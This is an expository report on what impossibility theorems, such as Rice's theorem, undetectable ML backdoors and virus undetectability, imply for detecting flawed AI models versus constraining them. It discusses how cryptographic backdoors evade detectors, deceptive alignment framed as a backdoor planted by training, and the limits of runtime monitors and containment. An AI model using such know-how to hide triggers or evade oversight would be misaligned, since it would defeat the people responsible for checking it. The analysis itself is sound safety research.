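# What Impossibility Results for Detection Imply for Alignment Strategy

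## What a detector is, and what an impossibility result says about it

An impossibility result for detection is a proof that no procedure of a stated kind can reliably find a certain flaw in a program or an AI model. The oldest come from the theory of computation, where Rice's theorem of 1953 covers almost any question about what a program computes. Computer scientists proved similar results about computer viruses in the 1980s, and cryptographers have proved them about neural networks since 2022. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, now cite these theorems when they argue about how far inspecting a model can justify trusting it.

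The practical question behind those arguments is where a developer should focus its effort when its model may hide bad behaviour. Good results in training do not rule out such behaviour. Hilton (2024) observed in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, is good at improving average performance on familiar inputs but gives no good guarantee about the worst case. The developer could search for the bad behaviour, try to remove it without first establishing that it is there (mitigation), or limit what the model can do whatever its intentions (constraint). Further training is an example of mitigation, and withholding permissions is an example of constraint. An impossibility result applies directly only to the search. Whether it is a reason to move staff to mitigation or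 constraint depends on which searches it rules out.

### What a detector has to work with

A detector is a procedure that examines a system, or its inputs and outputs, and returns a verdict on whether something is wrong. A sound detector never approves a bad system, and a complete one never raises a false alarm by rejecting a good one. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a detector that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete, but both are useless. Some practical tools give up completeness to keep soundness. A programming language's type checker, for example, may reject harmless programs to ensure that it never approves one with a certain kind of fault. The false alarm rate a developer can tolerate depends on how often the detector runs. At a rate of 1%, a detector that screens a million ordinary inputs a day raises ten thousand false alarms a day.

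What a detector can find also depends heavily on what it has access to. Suppose a program answers questions normally but does something harmful when the input is one particular password. The hidden change is a backdoor, and the password is its trigger. A tester with black-box access, who can send queries and read the outputs, would have to guess the password. A tester with white-box access, who sees all the code (or, for a neural network, all the weights, the numbers that training adjusts), can read the password if the programmer was careless enough to write it out. Security researchers often use these two terms for the attacker's access, but this report uses them for the detector's, as does *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper's running example is a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm. The bank can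 easily check the classifier's accuracy on cases it has held back, but these checks will almost certainly miss a hidden rule that approves any application in which someone has altered a few of the least significant bits of the loan amount in the right way.

Static detection means deciding whether a model is flawed without being given a suspect input. In runtime detection, the detector also gets a particular input and must decide whether it is triggering hidden behaviour. Anyone who has the password can run the program and watch what happens. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns runtime detection into a game. With equal probability, the detector receives either the original function and a random input, or the backdoored function and its trigger, and it must accept or reject. Random guessing wins half the time, so a useful detector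 must win more often than that.

The training record (the data, the random numbers, the intermediate versions of the model) is another source of evidence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Christiano and colleagues did this work, points this out in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. In one of its constructions, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had that key could easily spot the backdoor. Similarly, a developer who has watched all of training may know things that nobody could recover from the finished weights.

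### Three kinds of limit

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Suppose a vendor claims that its detector can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. A programmer can then write a program that runs the detector on its own code, deletes a file if the verdict is "never deletes", and stops without deleting anything if the verdict is "deletes". Either verdict is wrong, so the vendor's claim is false, however fast the computer running the detector.

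Other questions have answers that an algorithm could find, given an impractical amount of time. If the password in the earlier program is a random string of 128 bits, a tester could in principle try all 2^128 possibilities, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second. Whether a faster method exists depends on the program. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size ("polynomial time"), and they call a problem computationally hard if no efficient algorithm solves it.

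A statistical limit is different again, because the evidence is missing. Suppose two trainers each draw a random forty-digit number and build it into a model, and one of them keeps a copy. Because the two numbers come from the same distribution, no examination of the models, with any amount of computing power, could show which trainer kept the copy. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves something close to this for a class of deep networks, by showing that the full sets of weights of backdoored and honest models have nearly the same distribution.

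### Advantage, and the distance that caps it

"Nearly the same" has an exact meaning. Suppose a detector D examines a system that comes either from a clean source P or from a flawed source Q. Its advantage over guessing is

|Pr[D raises an alarm on a system from Q] − Pr[D raises an alarm on a system from P]|.

A detector that ignores its input has advantage 0, and a perfect one has advantage 1. If the two sources are equally likely, a detector with advantage a is correct with probability 1/2 + a/2, provided it flags the source it is meant to detect more often than the other.

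The total variation distance between P and Q, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A detector raising an alarm is an event, so no detector's advantage can exceed this distance. A detector with unlimited computing power can reach this limit by raising an alarm exactly when the outcome is more probable under Q than under P.

For example, one coin is fair and another lands heads 60% of the time. On a single toss, the largest gap between them is the difference in the probability of heads, 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The best detector answers "biased" on heads and "fair" on tails, and it is right 55% of the time. A detector can do better only by seeing more tosses.

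| Tosses | Total variation distance | Best chance of naming the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 84% |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | above 99% |

With 100 tosses the best rule is to answer "biased" on 56 heads or more.

A toss here is one draw from the trainer's procedure, so an auditor who holds a model's full weights has one toss. Running that model a million times adds no information, since the weights already fix how it behaves. More models from the same trainer would add information if the trainer made each one independently, but k models can raise the distance to at most k times its value for one. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the distance for their networks by roughly the square root of m/n, where a fixed random first layer compresses n input numbers into m. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a compression of ten thousand to one gives a distance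 of at most about 0.01, so an auditor with ten such models would have an advantage of at most about 0.1.

Each query a black-box tester makes may do very little to distinguish a misbehaving model from a clean one. If a model misbehaves on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have at most a 0.1% chance of hitting such an input. If they all miss, the tester sees the same results as for a clean model.

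Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable when the distance between them is so small that no algorithm, however slow, can reliably tell them apart. They are computationally indistinguishable when every efficient algorithm has only a negligible advantage at telling them apart, even if the distance between them is large. Goldwasser and colleagues use the standard definition of "negligible", which is that as a size parameter n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every other inverse power of n. Because this definition describes what happens as n grows, it does not give a number for a model of a particular size. To get one, cryptographers have to estimate how long the best known attack would take.

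### The order of the quantifiers

The file-deletion argument proves that for every detector there is a system it misjudges. It does not prove the stronger claim that there is one system every detector misjudges. The awkward program in the argument contains the code of the detector that misjudges it, and a different detector may well judge that program correctly.

Read literally, the stronger claim is never true of a single fixed system, because a detector that rejects everything judges a bad system correctly, and one that approves everything judges a good system correctly. Theorems that sound like the stronger claim are about systems that someone draws at random. The definition in Goldwasser and colleagues, for example, requires a backdooring procedure whose output no efficient detector can tell from honestly trained models. Once the attacker has drawn a particular model and key, a detector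 with that key written into it does exist, but only the attacker knows which detector it is.

A small change in the order in which the attacker and defender make their choices can make a possible detection task impossible. Christiano and colleagues call a class of functions defendable if some detection strategy wins with high probability for all input distributions and all original functions, on average over a randomly chosen trigger, against the worst backdoored function for that trigger. The detection strategy is fixed first, so the attacker may know it. The trigger is drawn at random after the original function is chosen and before the backdoored one is, so the attacker can't control it. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, present either one as the original, and pick an input on which the two differ. In general, the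 defender could then do no better than chance.

Neither form of the claim shows that a particular model will get past a particular detector. An impossibility theorem can refute a vendor's promise to catch every backdoor in every network, but no such theorem conflicts with a report that the vendor caught 95 of the 100 backdoors a rival team planted. Whether the next backdoor will resemble those 100 is an empirical question.

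### One-way functions, keys and obfuscation

Anyone who read the password program's code could find the password. Cryptography can fix this with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on a random output. The program stores only the function's output for the right password, then applies the function to each input and compares the results. A reader of the code can see that there is a check but cannot work out what passes it. The password now acts as a secret key, which is information that lets its holder easily do something that is infeasible for everyone else. Digital signatures extend this idea by letting the holder of a secret key sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signatures but cannot forge them.

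Proofs that use these tools rest on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that some problem has no efficient solution. The claim may be general (that one-way functions exist) or specific, such as that it is infeasible to approximate the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Specific assumptions sometimes fail. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the AI company's researchers had used a model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI that December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not behind the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards body. If an assumption fails, the theorem that rests on it no longer applies, but that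 alone does not provide a working detector.

Program obfuscation hides more than the password, by rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but its workings are unreadable. With a perfect obfuscator, someone reading the code would learn no more than someone who could only query the program, so even the password check would be hidden. Later results use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, their obfuscated forms are computationally indistinguishable. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptographers have good reasons to believe it exists, but that constructions built on it are far too inefficient for practical use.

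### Flaws that someone plants and flaws that training produces

All of these tools require an adversary who chooses the trigger, keeps the key and tries to hide the change. Ordinary training has no such adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues make a related distinction between their backdoors and natural adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong after a slight alteration. Anyone can find and exploit a natural adversarial example, but only someone with the key can use a planted backdoor.

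The flaw that most worries alignment researchers is one that nobody planted. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later, and ARC treats it as a backdoor with the training process as the attacker. ARC acknowledges that an unrestricted attacker always wins the game, and that any particular restriction may not describe training realistically. It considers ordinary training rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as its own obfuscated construction, but still takes the possibility of obfuscation seriously because most trained networks are already largely unreadable to researchers.

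The mismatch can also make detection look easier than it is. The defences that Christiano and colleagues prove to work rely on the trigger being random, but a deceptively aligned model would act on signs that training was over.

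## Rice's theorem and the claim that alignment cannot be verified

In 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the file-deletion argument works for almost any question about what programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input, and not on how the code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever output the letter X. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has more than a thousand lines, which a computer can easily check.

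"Never harms anyone" would also be a non-trivial semantic property, if someone could define harm precisely, and so would "always does what its developers intend". Several authors have concluded that nobody can verify alignment in general, and have based very different strategies on that conclusion.

### The proof for harm

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program T, given an input I, stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936, by an argument like the one about file deletion, that no algorithm can do this for every T and I.

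Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, gave the version for harm. Suppose someone has a perfect checker, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and correctly answers whether running program R on data D will harm people. For any T and I, a programmer can write a program called HaltHarm that takes two steps:

1. Run T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
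2. Carry out a fixed harmful action.

HaltHarm reaches the second step and does harm if and only if T halts. The checker's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist. Replacing the harmful action with suitable behaviour extends the proof to other properties. For example, if the second step is self-copying, the proof shows that virus detection is undecidable.

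If a program will do harm on a given input, a tester who runs it on that input in an adequate simulation will eventually see the harm. But the tester can't, in general, establish that a program that has done nothing harmful for a year never will.

### Containment that depends on judging harm

Alfonseca and colleagues study whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, can be contained. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. They assume that it can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input, so it might run HaltHarm. It follows that no algorithm solves the containment problem in every case. They concede that the best case in practice is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. Most engineers would be very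 happy with such a rate, and the theorem does not rule it out, though the paper does not show how to achieve it.

The words "lets it act otherwise" make the paper's definition of containment narrower than the usual one. Suppose a developer runs the machine on a computer with no network connection and no control over any equipment. Nobody has to compute Harm to enforce this restriction. Most people would call the machine contained, but by the paper's definition it is not, because the restriction blocks some harmless actions along with harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this kind of isolation and object that complete isolation gives up the benefits of the machine, and that even a narrow channel of communication might let it manipulate the people at the other end. Both objections are serious, but neither follows from computability theory. Whether a fixed restriction is safe depends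 on whether it holds and on what the machine can do within it.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued that a limit on verifying arbitrary programs need not apply to a particular one. They pointed out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Engineers have even proved that an operating system meets its specification. A developer only has to certify the program it intends to deploy, and it can design that program to be easy to check.

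Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They argued that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets a specification) works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine restricted in that way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER answered that a very capable AI need not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

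CSER is right about the theorem, but its reply is less reassuring about current AI than about conventional software. Coding agents routinely run programs they have just written. The developer of a neural network chooses the architecture, the data and the objective, but the training algorithm sets the weights, so nobody has designed the resulting program to be readable. CSER observed that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That is true of ordinary code, and there is no reason to think training produces anything like HaltHarm either. But as CSER acknowledged, a program that is predictable in principle can still be far too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

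An example in the 2021 paper now illustrates CSER's point. Busy beavers are small abstract programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No algorithm can identify them at every size, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, and larger sizes have not been settled.

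### Systems that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica accept Rice's theorem and propose building systems to which it does not apply. They set out the argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), whose journal version is *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that looks at an AI's input and output and approves or rejects the output. They then use Rice's theorem to prove that no verifier can decide, for every AI, whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They acknowledge that this restates an established theorem.

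They recommend guaranteeing alignment through the architecture instead of checking for it afterwards. Developers would start from a few components that they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They would also ensure that the system always reaches a final state. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops, since it consists of a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. A language model that generates text until it produces an end marker might not stop, so developers impose a maximum length. If a developer puts the model in a loop as an agent, the loop needs its own limit, such as a counter that shuts the system down after a set number of steps.

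Guaranteed halting is not enough to make other properties, such as alignment, decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it is. For example, a program could take a number n, run T on I for n steps, and output something harmful if T has stopped by then and something harmless if not. This program halts on every input, but it produces harmful output for some n if and only if T halts on I, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such programs are safe. A fixed cap on the number of steps, which the counter would provide, does make the question decidable, because a program that always stops within k steps can read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

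A finite set of possibilities can still be far too large to check. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for something like 2^80 possibilities rather than 2^1,000,000. A computer making a billion billion checks a second would get through 2^80 in about two weeks, but there are already more possible eleven-character prompts than that, at eight bits per character. Their more practical suggestion is to run the judge on every output and substitute a harmless default whenever the judge rejects one. This guarantees that the judge approves everything the system outputs, without anyone having to verify the model. The developer still has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty, and a judge that checks outputs one at a time may miss harm that an agent does through a series of individually acceptable steps.

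Rice's theorem also applies to systems that modify themselves. For many rules of self-modification, whether a program's next change preserves its safety is a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can decide it for every program. The developer could permit only changes that provably preserve safety, or pause the system after each change and check the new version. If the system keeps running during the check, it runs uncertified until the check ends.

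Undecidability also arises for finite machines. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure, so no general procedure can certify safety properties across finite hardware of every possible size. But the question remains decidable for one machine of a given size.

Undecidability has also led some researchers to abandon guarantees. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that because perfect alignment is impossible, people should cultivate a variety of competing AI agents so that none dominates. In their experiment, language models debated ten ethical topics, producing 1,029 comments, while contrarian participants tried to change the others' positions. Open models shifted more often and covered a wider range of views than proprietary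 ones. The experiment measured changes of opinion, not harm prevented, so it is weak evidence that diversity makes AI safer. Alfonseca, Melo and Hernández-Espinosa start from essentially the same theorem but reach incompatible views of what verification can contribute, because they add different premises about what a useful AI must be able to do or how competing agents will behave.

### Rejecting what the checker cannot prove

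Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and is both sound and complete. A checker can still be sound and always finish if it is incomplete, as type checkers are. Such a checker for AI systems would approve a system only if it found a proof. A developer could also require a system's supplier to provide the proof, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

A sound checker can fail to approve a good neural network. Suppose a network takes an input between 0 and 1. Two of its units each pass the input on unchanged, and the output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. The developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5. A checker that tracks only the range of each unit finds that both lie between 0 and 1, and can conclude only that the output lies between −1 and 1. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, so the checker must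 withhold approval. If it splits the input range at 0.5 and checks each half separately, each unit's range is half as wide. The checker can then show that the output lies between −0.5 and 0.5 on both halves, which proves the claim.

Real verifiers use tighter bounds and many more splits. One of them, PyRAT, computes ranges that always contain every output the network can produce, according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For one common type of network, it also always reaches a definite answer given enough time. The competition's scoring heavily favours soundness, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown", and a 150-point deduction for a wrong answer.

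A sound but incomplete checker may approve nothing worth deploying, which would make it useless to a developer. Rice's theorem does not determine how often this will happen, which depends on the systems, the property and the checker.

### How hard finite networks are to check

Questions about the behaviour of a fixed-size network with finitely many possible inputs are decidable, since a computer could try every input. But a 32 by 32 pixel colour image at 24 bits a pixel has 2^24,576 possible values, too many to try. Verifiers therefore analyse whole sets of inputs at once, and the relevant limit for them is computational hardness.

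The standard result concerns ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits, such as a classification the developer wants to exclude. Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a solution can be checked quickly but no efficient algorithm always finds one unless P = NP, which few theorists expect. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and found that the problem remains NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, or when the weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number).

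*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) traces the difficulty of the reachability problem to the ReLU units rather than the input values. Once the on-off state of every unit is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods solve the problem quickly. But a hundred units have up to 2^100 on-off patterns. Other architectures can be harder still. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites a result that verifying even simple properties of one idealised type of transformer (the architecture behind language models) can require exponential memory. He adds that these are worst-case results, which do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

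*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines the hardness results to show that no procedure for verifying alignment over an unrestricted set of inputs can be sound, complete and tractable (finishing in polynomial time), though any two are possible together. This trilemma follows from one theorem alone, which shows that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable because the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not such systems, since they have fixed context windows and finite precision, so NP-hardness is the limit that matters for them.

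The second theorem shows that a sound and tractable verifier must be incomplete, because it can examine only a limited number of inputs, and a good and a bad system may agree on all of them. This is correct for a verifier with black-box access. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system, while the proof allows it only to send queries. In the paper's main example, a system outputs 1 when its input exceeds a number θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that can read θ needs only one comparison to decide whether the system is aligned. Even a single query at 0.05 is enough to classify the system correctly unless θ is exactly 0.05, since the output is 1 only if θ is below 0.05.

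The accompanying experiment has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output above a threshold in a square region, then checked it with a fast method that tracks ranges. The method certified areas of up to 49% of the region but could not certify all of it. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the second theorem predicts, but it comes from the looseness of the method. The 32 hidden units divide the input plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so a computer could check the whole region exactly in moments. The paper also makes a good practical recommendation that does not depend on the second theorem or the experiment. It says that anyone who makes a safety claim should specify which of the three properties they have given up and what the remaining guarantee covers and leaves out.

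The annual competition makes it easier to judge how far verifiers get in practice. Eight teams took part in 2025, on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools the following year. Each tool ran on one cloud machine with at most one graphics card, of up to 24 gigabytes, and the time limits for each set of problems totalled at most six hours. The networks include several small image classifiers, a vision transformer and VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as VGG-16.

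The properties are also modest. A typical proof shows only that a classifier keeps the same label for one particular image as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. One competing tool's method scales better to large networks but offers only probabilistic guarantees. None of this comes close to certifying that a language model will behave well on every prompt, partly because of the size of the computation and partly because nobody has written down the property to check.

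### When the proof covers the wrong property

All these theorems assume a definition of good behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a precise account of harm, Melo and colleagues a finished judge, and Agarwal a mathematical measure of alignment. Großmann argues that such definitions are not available in an open world. People's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI, and even a fixed definition may depend on facts that nobody yet knows. In his example, an AI helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless, but it could become dangerous if a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction later emerged. A proof completed before then would have relied on a definition that missed this danger.

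Even a proof of a very simple specification may not hold for the system that people actually run, because verifiers typically reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. The competition's earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove that a network had a property while another produced a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but they acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the software does its arithmetic.

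Großmann's objection is stronger against broad properties such as "does no harm" than against narrow ones. He accepts that developers can specify some targets explicitly, such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. Proving that an agent keeps to such a list doesn't require predicting what each action will do to the world. But someone still has to decide, without help from the proof, which actions are safe enough to include.

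## Computer viruses, where detection is undecidable and security came to rely on limits too

Computer security has had an impossibility result for detection since the 1980s. Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) defined a virus by its ability to infect other programs, which means changing them so that they contain a copy of the virus, sometimes an altered one. Cohen wrote his first experimental virus in eight hours in November 1983. He tested it five times on a shared Unix machine, with the administrators' permission. It gave him every right on the system in under an hour each time, and once in under five minutes. The administrators then banned further security experiments.

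Cohen first considered limiting the spread of viruses by constraining what users could do. A virus spreads because users share programs, pass on what they receive, and can run any data as a program. Isolating users from each other would stop it, and Cohen called isolation the only provably safe policy of the time. But isolation is unacceptable to anyone who wants to use other people's work. A milder policy would make information unusable once users had passed it on more than a set number of times. But tracing information flow exactly is NP-complete, and Cohen argued that cautious approximations would block more and more legitimate sharing until users were nearly isolated anyway. He therefore turned to finding and removing viruses.

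### Two proofs about virus detectors

His proof that this cannot always work uses the file-deletion argument, but replaces deletion with infection. The program infects others only if the detector classifies it as "not a virus". Rice's theorem does not quite cover this case, because whether a program's output is a copy of itself depends on the program's text as well as on what it computes.

Cohen argued that watching behaviour does not help, since viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. Even a compiler meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. It compiles itself only on certain inputs, so a detector would have to recognise those inputs, which brings back the original problem. This is an argument against a perfect test for illegitimate behaviour, and an operating system can still block a specified action.

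He also maintained that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it. One of his example viruses began every infected file with the line 1234567, which is easy to look for, although an attacker who knew about the check could change the line. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, Chess and White (2000) proved that some viruses have no error-free detector, even when the defender has a sample and has analysed it completely.

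They treat a virus as a family of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. In their example, every copy runs a subroutine on its own code and spreads only if the subroutine does not return "true". When it spreads, it replaces the subroutine in the new copy with a random program. For any detector C, some possible copy therefore has C as its subroutine. C misclassifies that copy either way, because the copy exits without spreading if C classifies it as infected and spreads if C classifies it as clean.

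Cohen had proved that every detector fails on some virus. Chess and White proved the stronger result that there is a single virus on which every detector fails. This is possible because their virus is an infinite family of programs, and different detectors fail on different members. The result still holds under a looser definition of detection, which allows the detector to also flag programs infected with some other virus.

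Chess and White thought their result had little practical importance. A scanner could flag everything built to the same pattern, including copies that never spread, and no user would object to those false alarms. They noted that every widely used scanner already raised false alarms on some harmless files, because it relied on approximate signs such as a particular string in a particular place. Almost none of those files will ever be on anyone's computer. In practice, a good scanner has to catch the working copies of a virus while flagging very few of the innocent programs that people actually use, and neither theorem rules this out.

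Chess and White saw Cohen's theorem as useful mainly for dismissing, without detailed study, any claim to detect all viruses, known and unknown. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concluded that defenders should redefine the problem and aim for methods that work well in practice.

Virus scanners have an advantage that an inspector of AI models may lack. A virus has to spread, so once one victim supplies a sample, the scanner's vendor can look for the same pattern on every other computer. A hidden flaw in an AI model may exist only in that model, and then the inspector has no earlier sample to compare it with.

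### Limits that were older than the theorem

Undecidability is a good reason to limit what programs can do, but it was not the original reason, since such limits predate Cohen's first virus. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, trace the rewriting of untrusted programs to enforce security rules back to at least 1969. They also cite a 1972 report on reference monitors, which check each attempt to use a file or other resource against a set of rules. The principle of least privilege, that each user or program should have only the access its task requires, dates from 1975.

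Later protections also had practical motives. One form of sandboxing, described in 1993, edits a program before it runs, inserting checks that keep it within its own area of memory. Browsers that download and run small programs made such protections more useful. Scanners remained in use, but their mistakes matter less when there are other limits. A virus that a scanner misses cannot infect other programs from a process that has no permission to modify them.

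However, a limit has to suit the threat it is meant to stop. In 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a Univac computer that used the Bell-LaPadula rules, which stop secrets from reaching people with lower clearance. The virus spread from a lower security level to a higher one without exploiting any flaw, because the rules allow information, including programs, to move upwards.

Code signing restricts a host computer to running programs that carry a digital signature from a trusted supplier. The signature is evidence of where a program came from, but it doesn't show what the program will do. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, called this kind of scheme weak because trusted people, and the compilers they write, can make mistakes or even act maliciously.

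Necula proposed that the supplier should send a proof of safety with the program instead:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each.
2. The supplier compiles the program and proves a logical formula, computed from the code, which implies that the code obeys the policy.
3. The host computes the formula for itself, checks the proof and, if it is valid, runs the program without further checks.

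The host has to trust its own checker and policy, but not the supplier. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The checker is sound but incomplete, since it rejects even harmless programs that arrive without a valid proof.

The properties proved in Necula's examples were narrow. One example was a hand-optimised function that adds up the numbers in a list. Its proof establishes that the function reads only valid memory and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer, but not that the integer is the correct total.

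### Stopping a program at the forbidden step

A host that cannot get a proof can watch the program as it runs. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees each step a program is about to take and can only allow the step or terminate the program. Reference monitors, firewalls and most protections built into operating systems and hardware work in this way. Schneider represented a run of a program as a sequence of steps, and derived three conditions that any enforceable policy must meet:

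1. The policy judges each run by itself, so a program complies exactly when every one of its possible runs is acceptable.
2. If a run is unacceptable at some point, nothing the program does afterwards can make it acceptable. The monitor cannot overlook a violation in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the program might stop first.
3. Every unacceptable run is already unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

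Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some specified bad thing never happens. A monitor can enforce such a policy if it can recognise the forbidden step and block it in time.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file, which might be secret. To enforce this rule, the monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read the file.

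| Step the program attempts | What the monitor remembers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | File not read | Allowed |
| Read the secret file | File not read | Allowed, and the monitor records it |
| Do a calculation | File read | Allowed |
| Send a message | File read | The monitor terminates the program |

Suppose the calculation runs another program T on an input I, as in HaltHarm. No algorithm can then predict, for every T and I, whether the program will break the rule, but the monitor does not need to predict this. If T runs forever, the program never sends a second message, and if T halts, the monitor terminates the program before it sends one. Hamlen and colleagues describe this as the general way monitors enforce undecidable policies.

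This is the strongest theoretical argument for moving effort from detection to constraint. It also applies to AI agents if software outside the model can block the forbidden action. But monitoring a program as it runs has two drawbacks that analysing it beforehand avoids. It adds a check to each relevant step, and it may detect a violation when the work is half done, so that someone has to undo the earlier steps.

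Schneider's result also depends on how well the developer has set up the monitor. The program must not be able to tamper with the monitor, and the monitor must have enough control to stop the program. The definition of "send" must cover every way of sending a message, including any obscure ones. If the developer overlooks one, the program could use it to leak the secret even if the monitor enforces the written rule perfectly.

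### Policies that a monitor cannot enforce

The file rule blocks some harmless messages, since a program that has read the secret may still have unrelated messages to send. A more precise policy would allow any message that reveals nothing about the secret. That policy fails Schneider's first condition, so no monitor of his kind can enforce it exactly.

Suppose the secret is a single bit, and two programs read it. The first always sends "yes", while the second sends "yes" if the bit is 1 and "no" if it is 0. When the bit is 1, both programs take the same visible steps, but only the second reveals the secret. The programs differ in what they would have done if the bit had been 0, which a monitor watching one run cannot see. The monitor could block both messages, but that would enforce a stricter policy than the developer wanted.

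A policy that requires something to happen eventually does not meet the third condition. For example, after a customer pays, a monitor can stop a seller's program from doing anything except delivering the service. It cannot make the program deliver the service, because the program can do nothing, and at every point there is still time to deliver. A fixed deadline in seconds would make the failure visible after a finite time, but the monitor still could not enforce the deadline, because it would pass even if the monitor terminated the program.

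Hamlen and colleagues concluded from cases of this kind that Schneider's conditions give only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. A violation may become detectable in a finite run, but too late for the monitor to enforce the policy. In their example, a service lends a resource to a program, then lends it to another once the first declares that it has finished. If the first program uses the resource again, the monitor can detect that the declaration was false, but by then both programs have access and the service cannot revoke it from either. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to determine at the time of the declaration whether the first program would ever use the resource again, which is undecidable.

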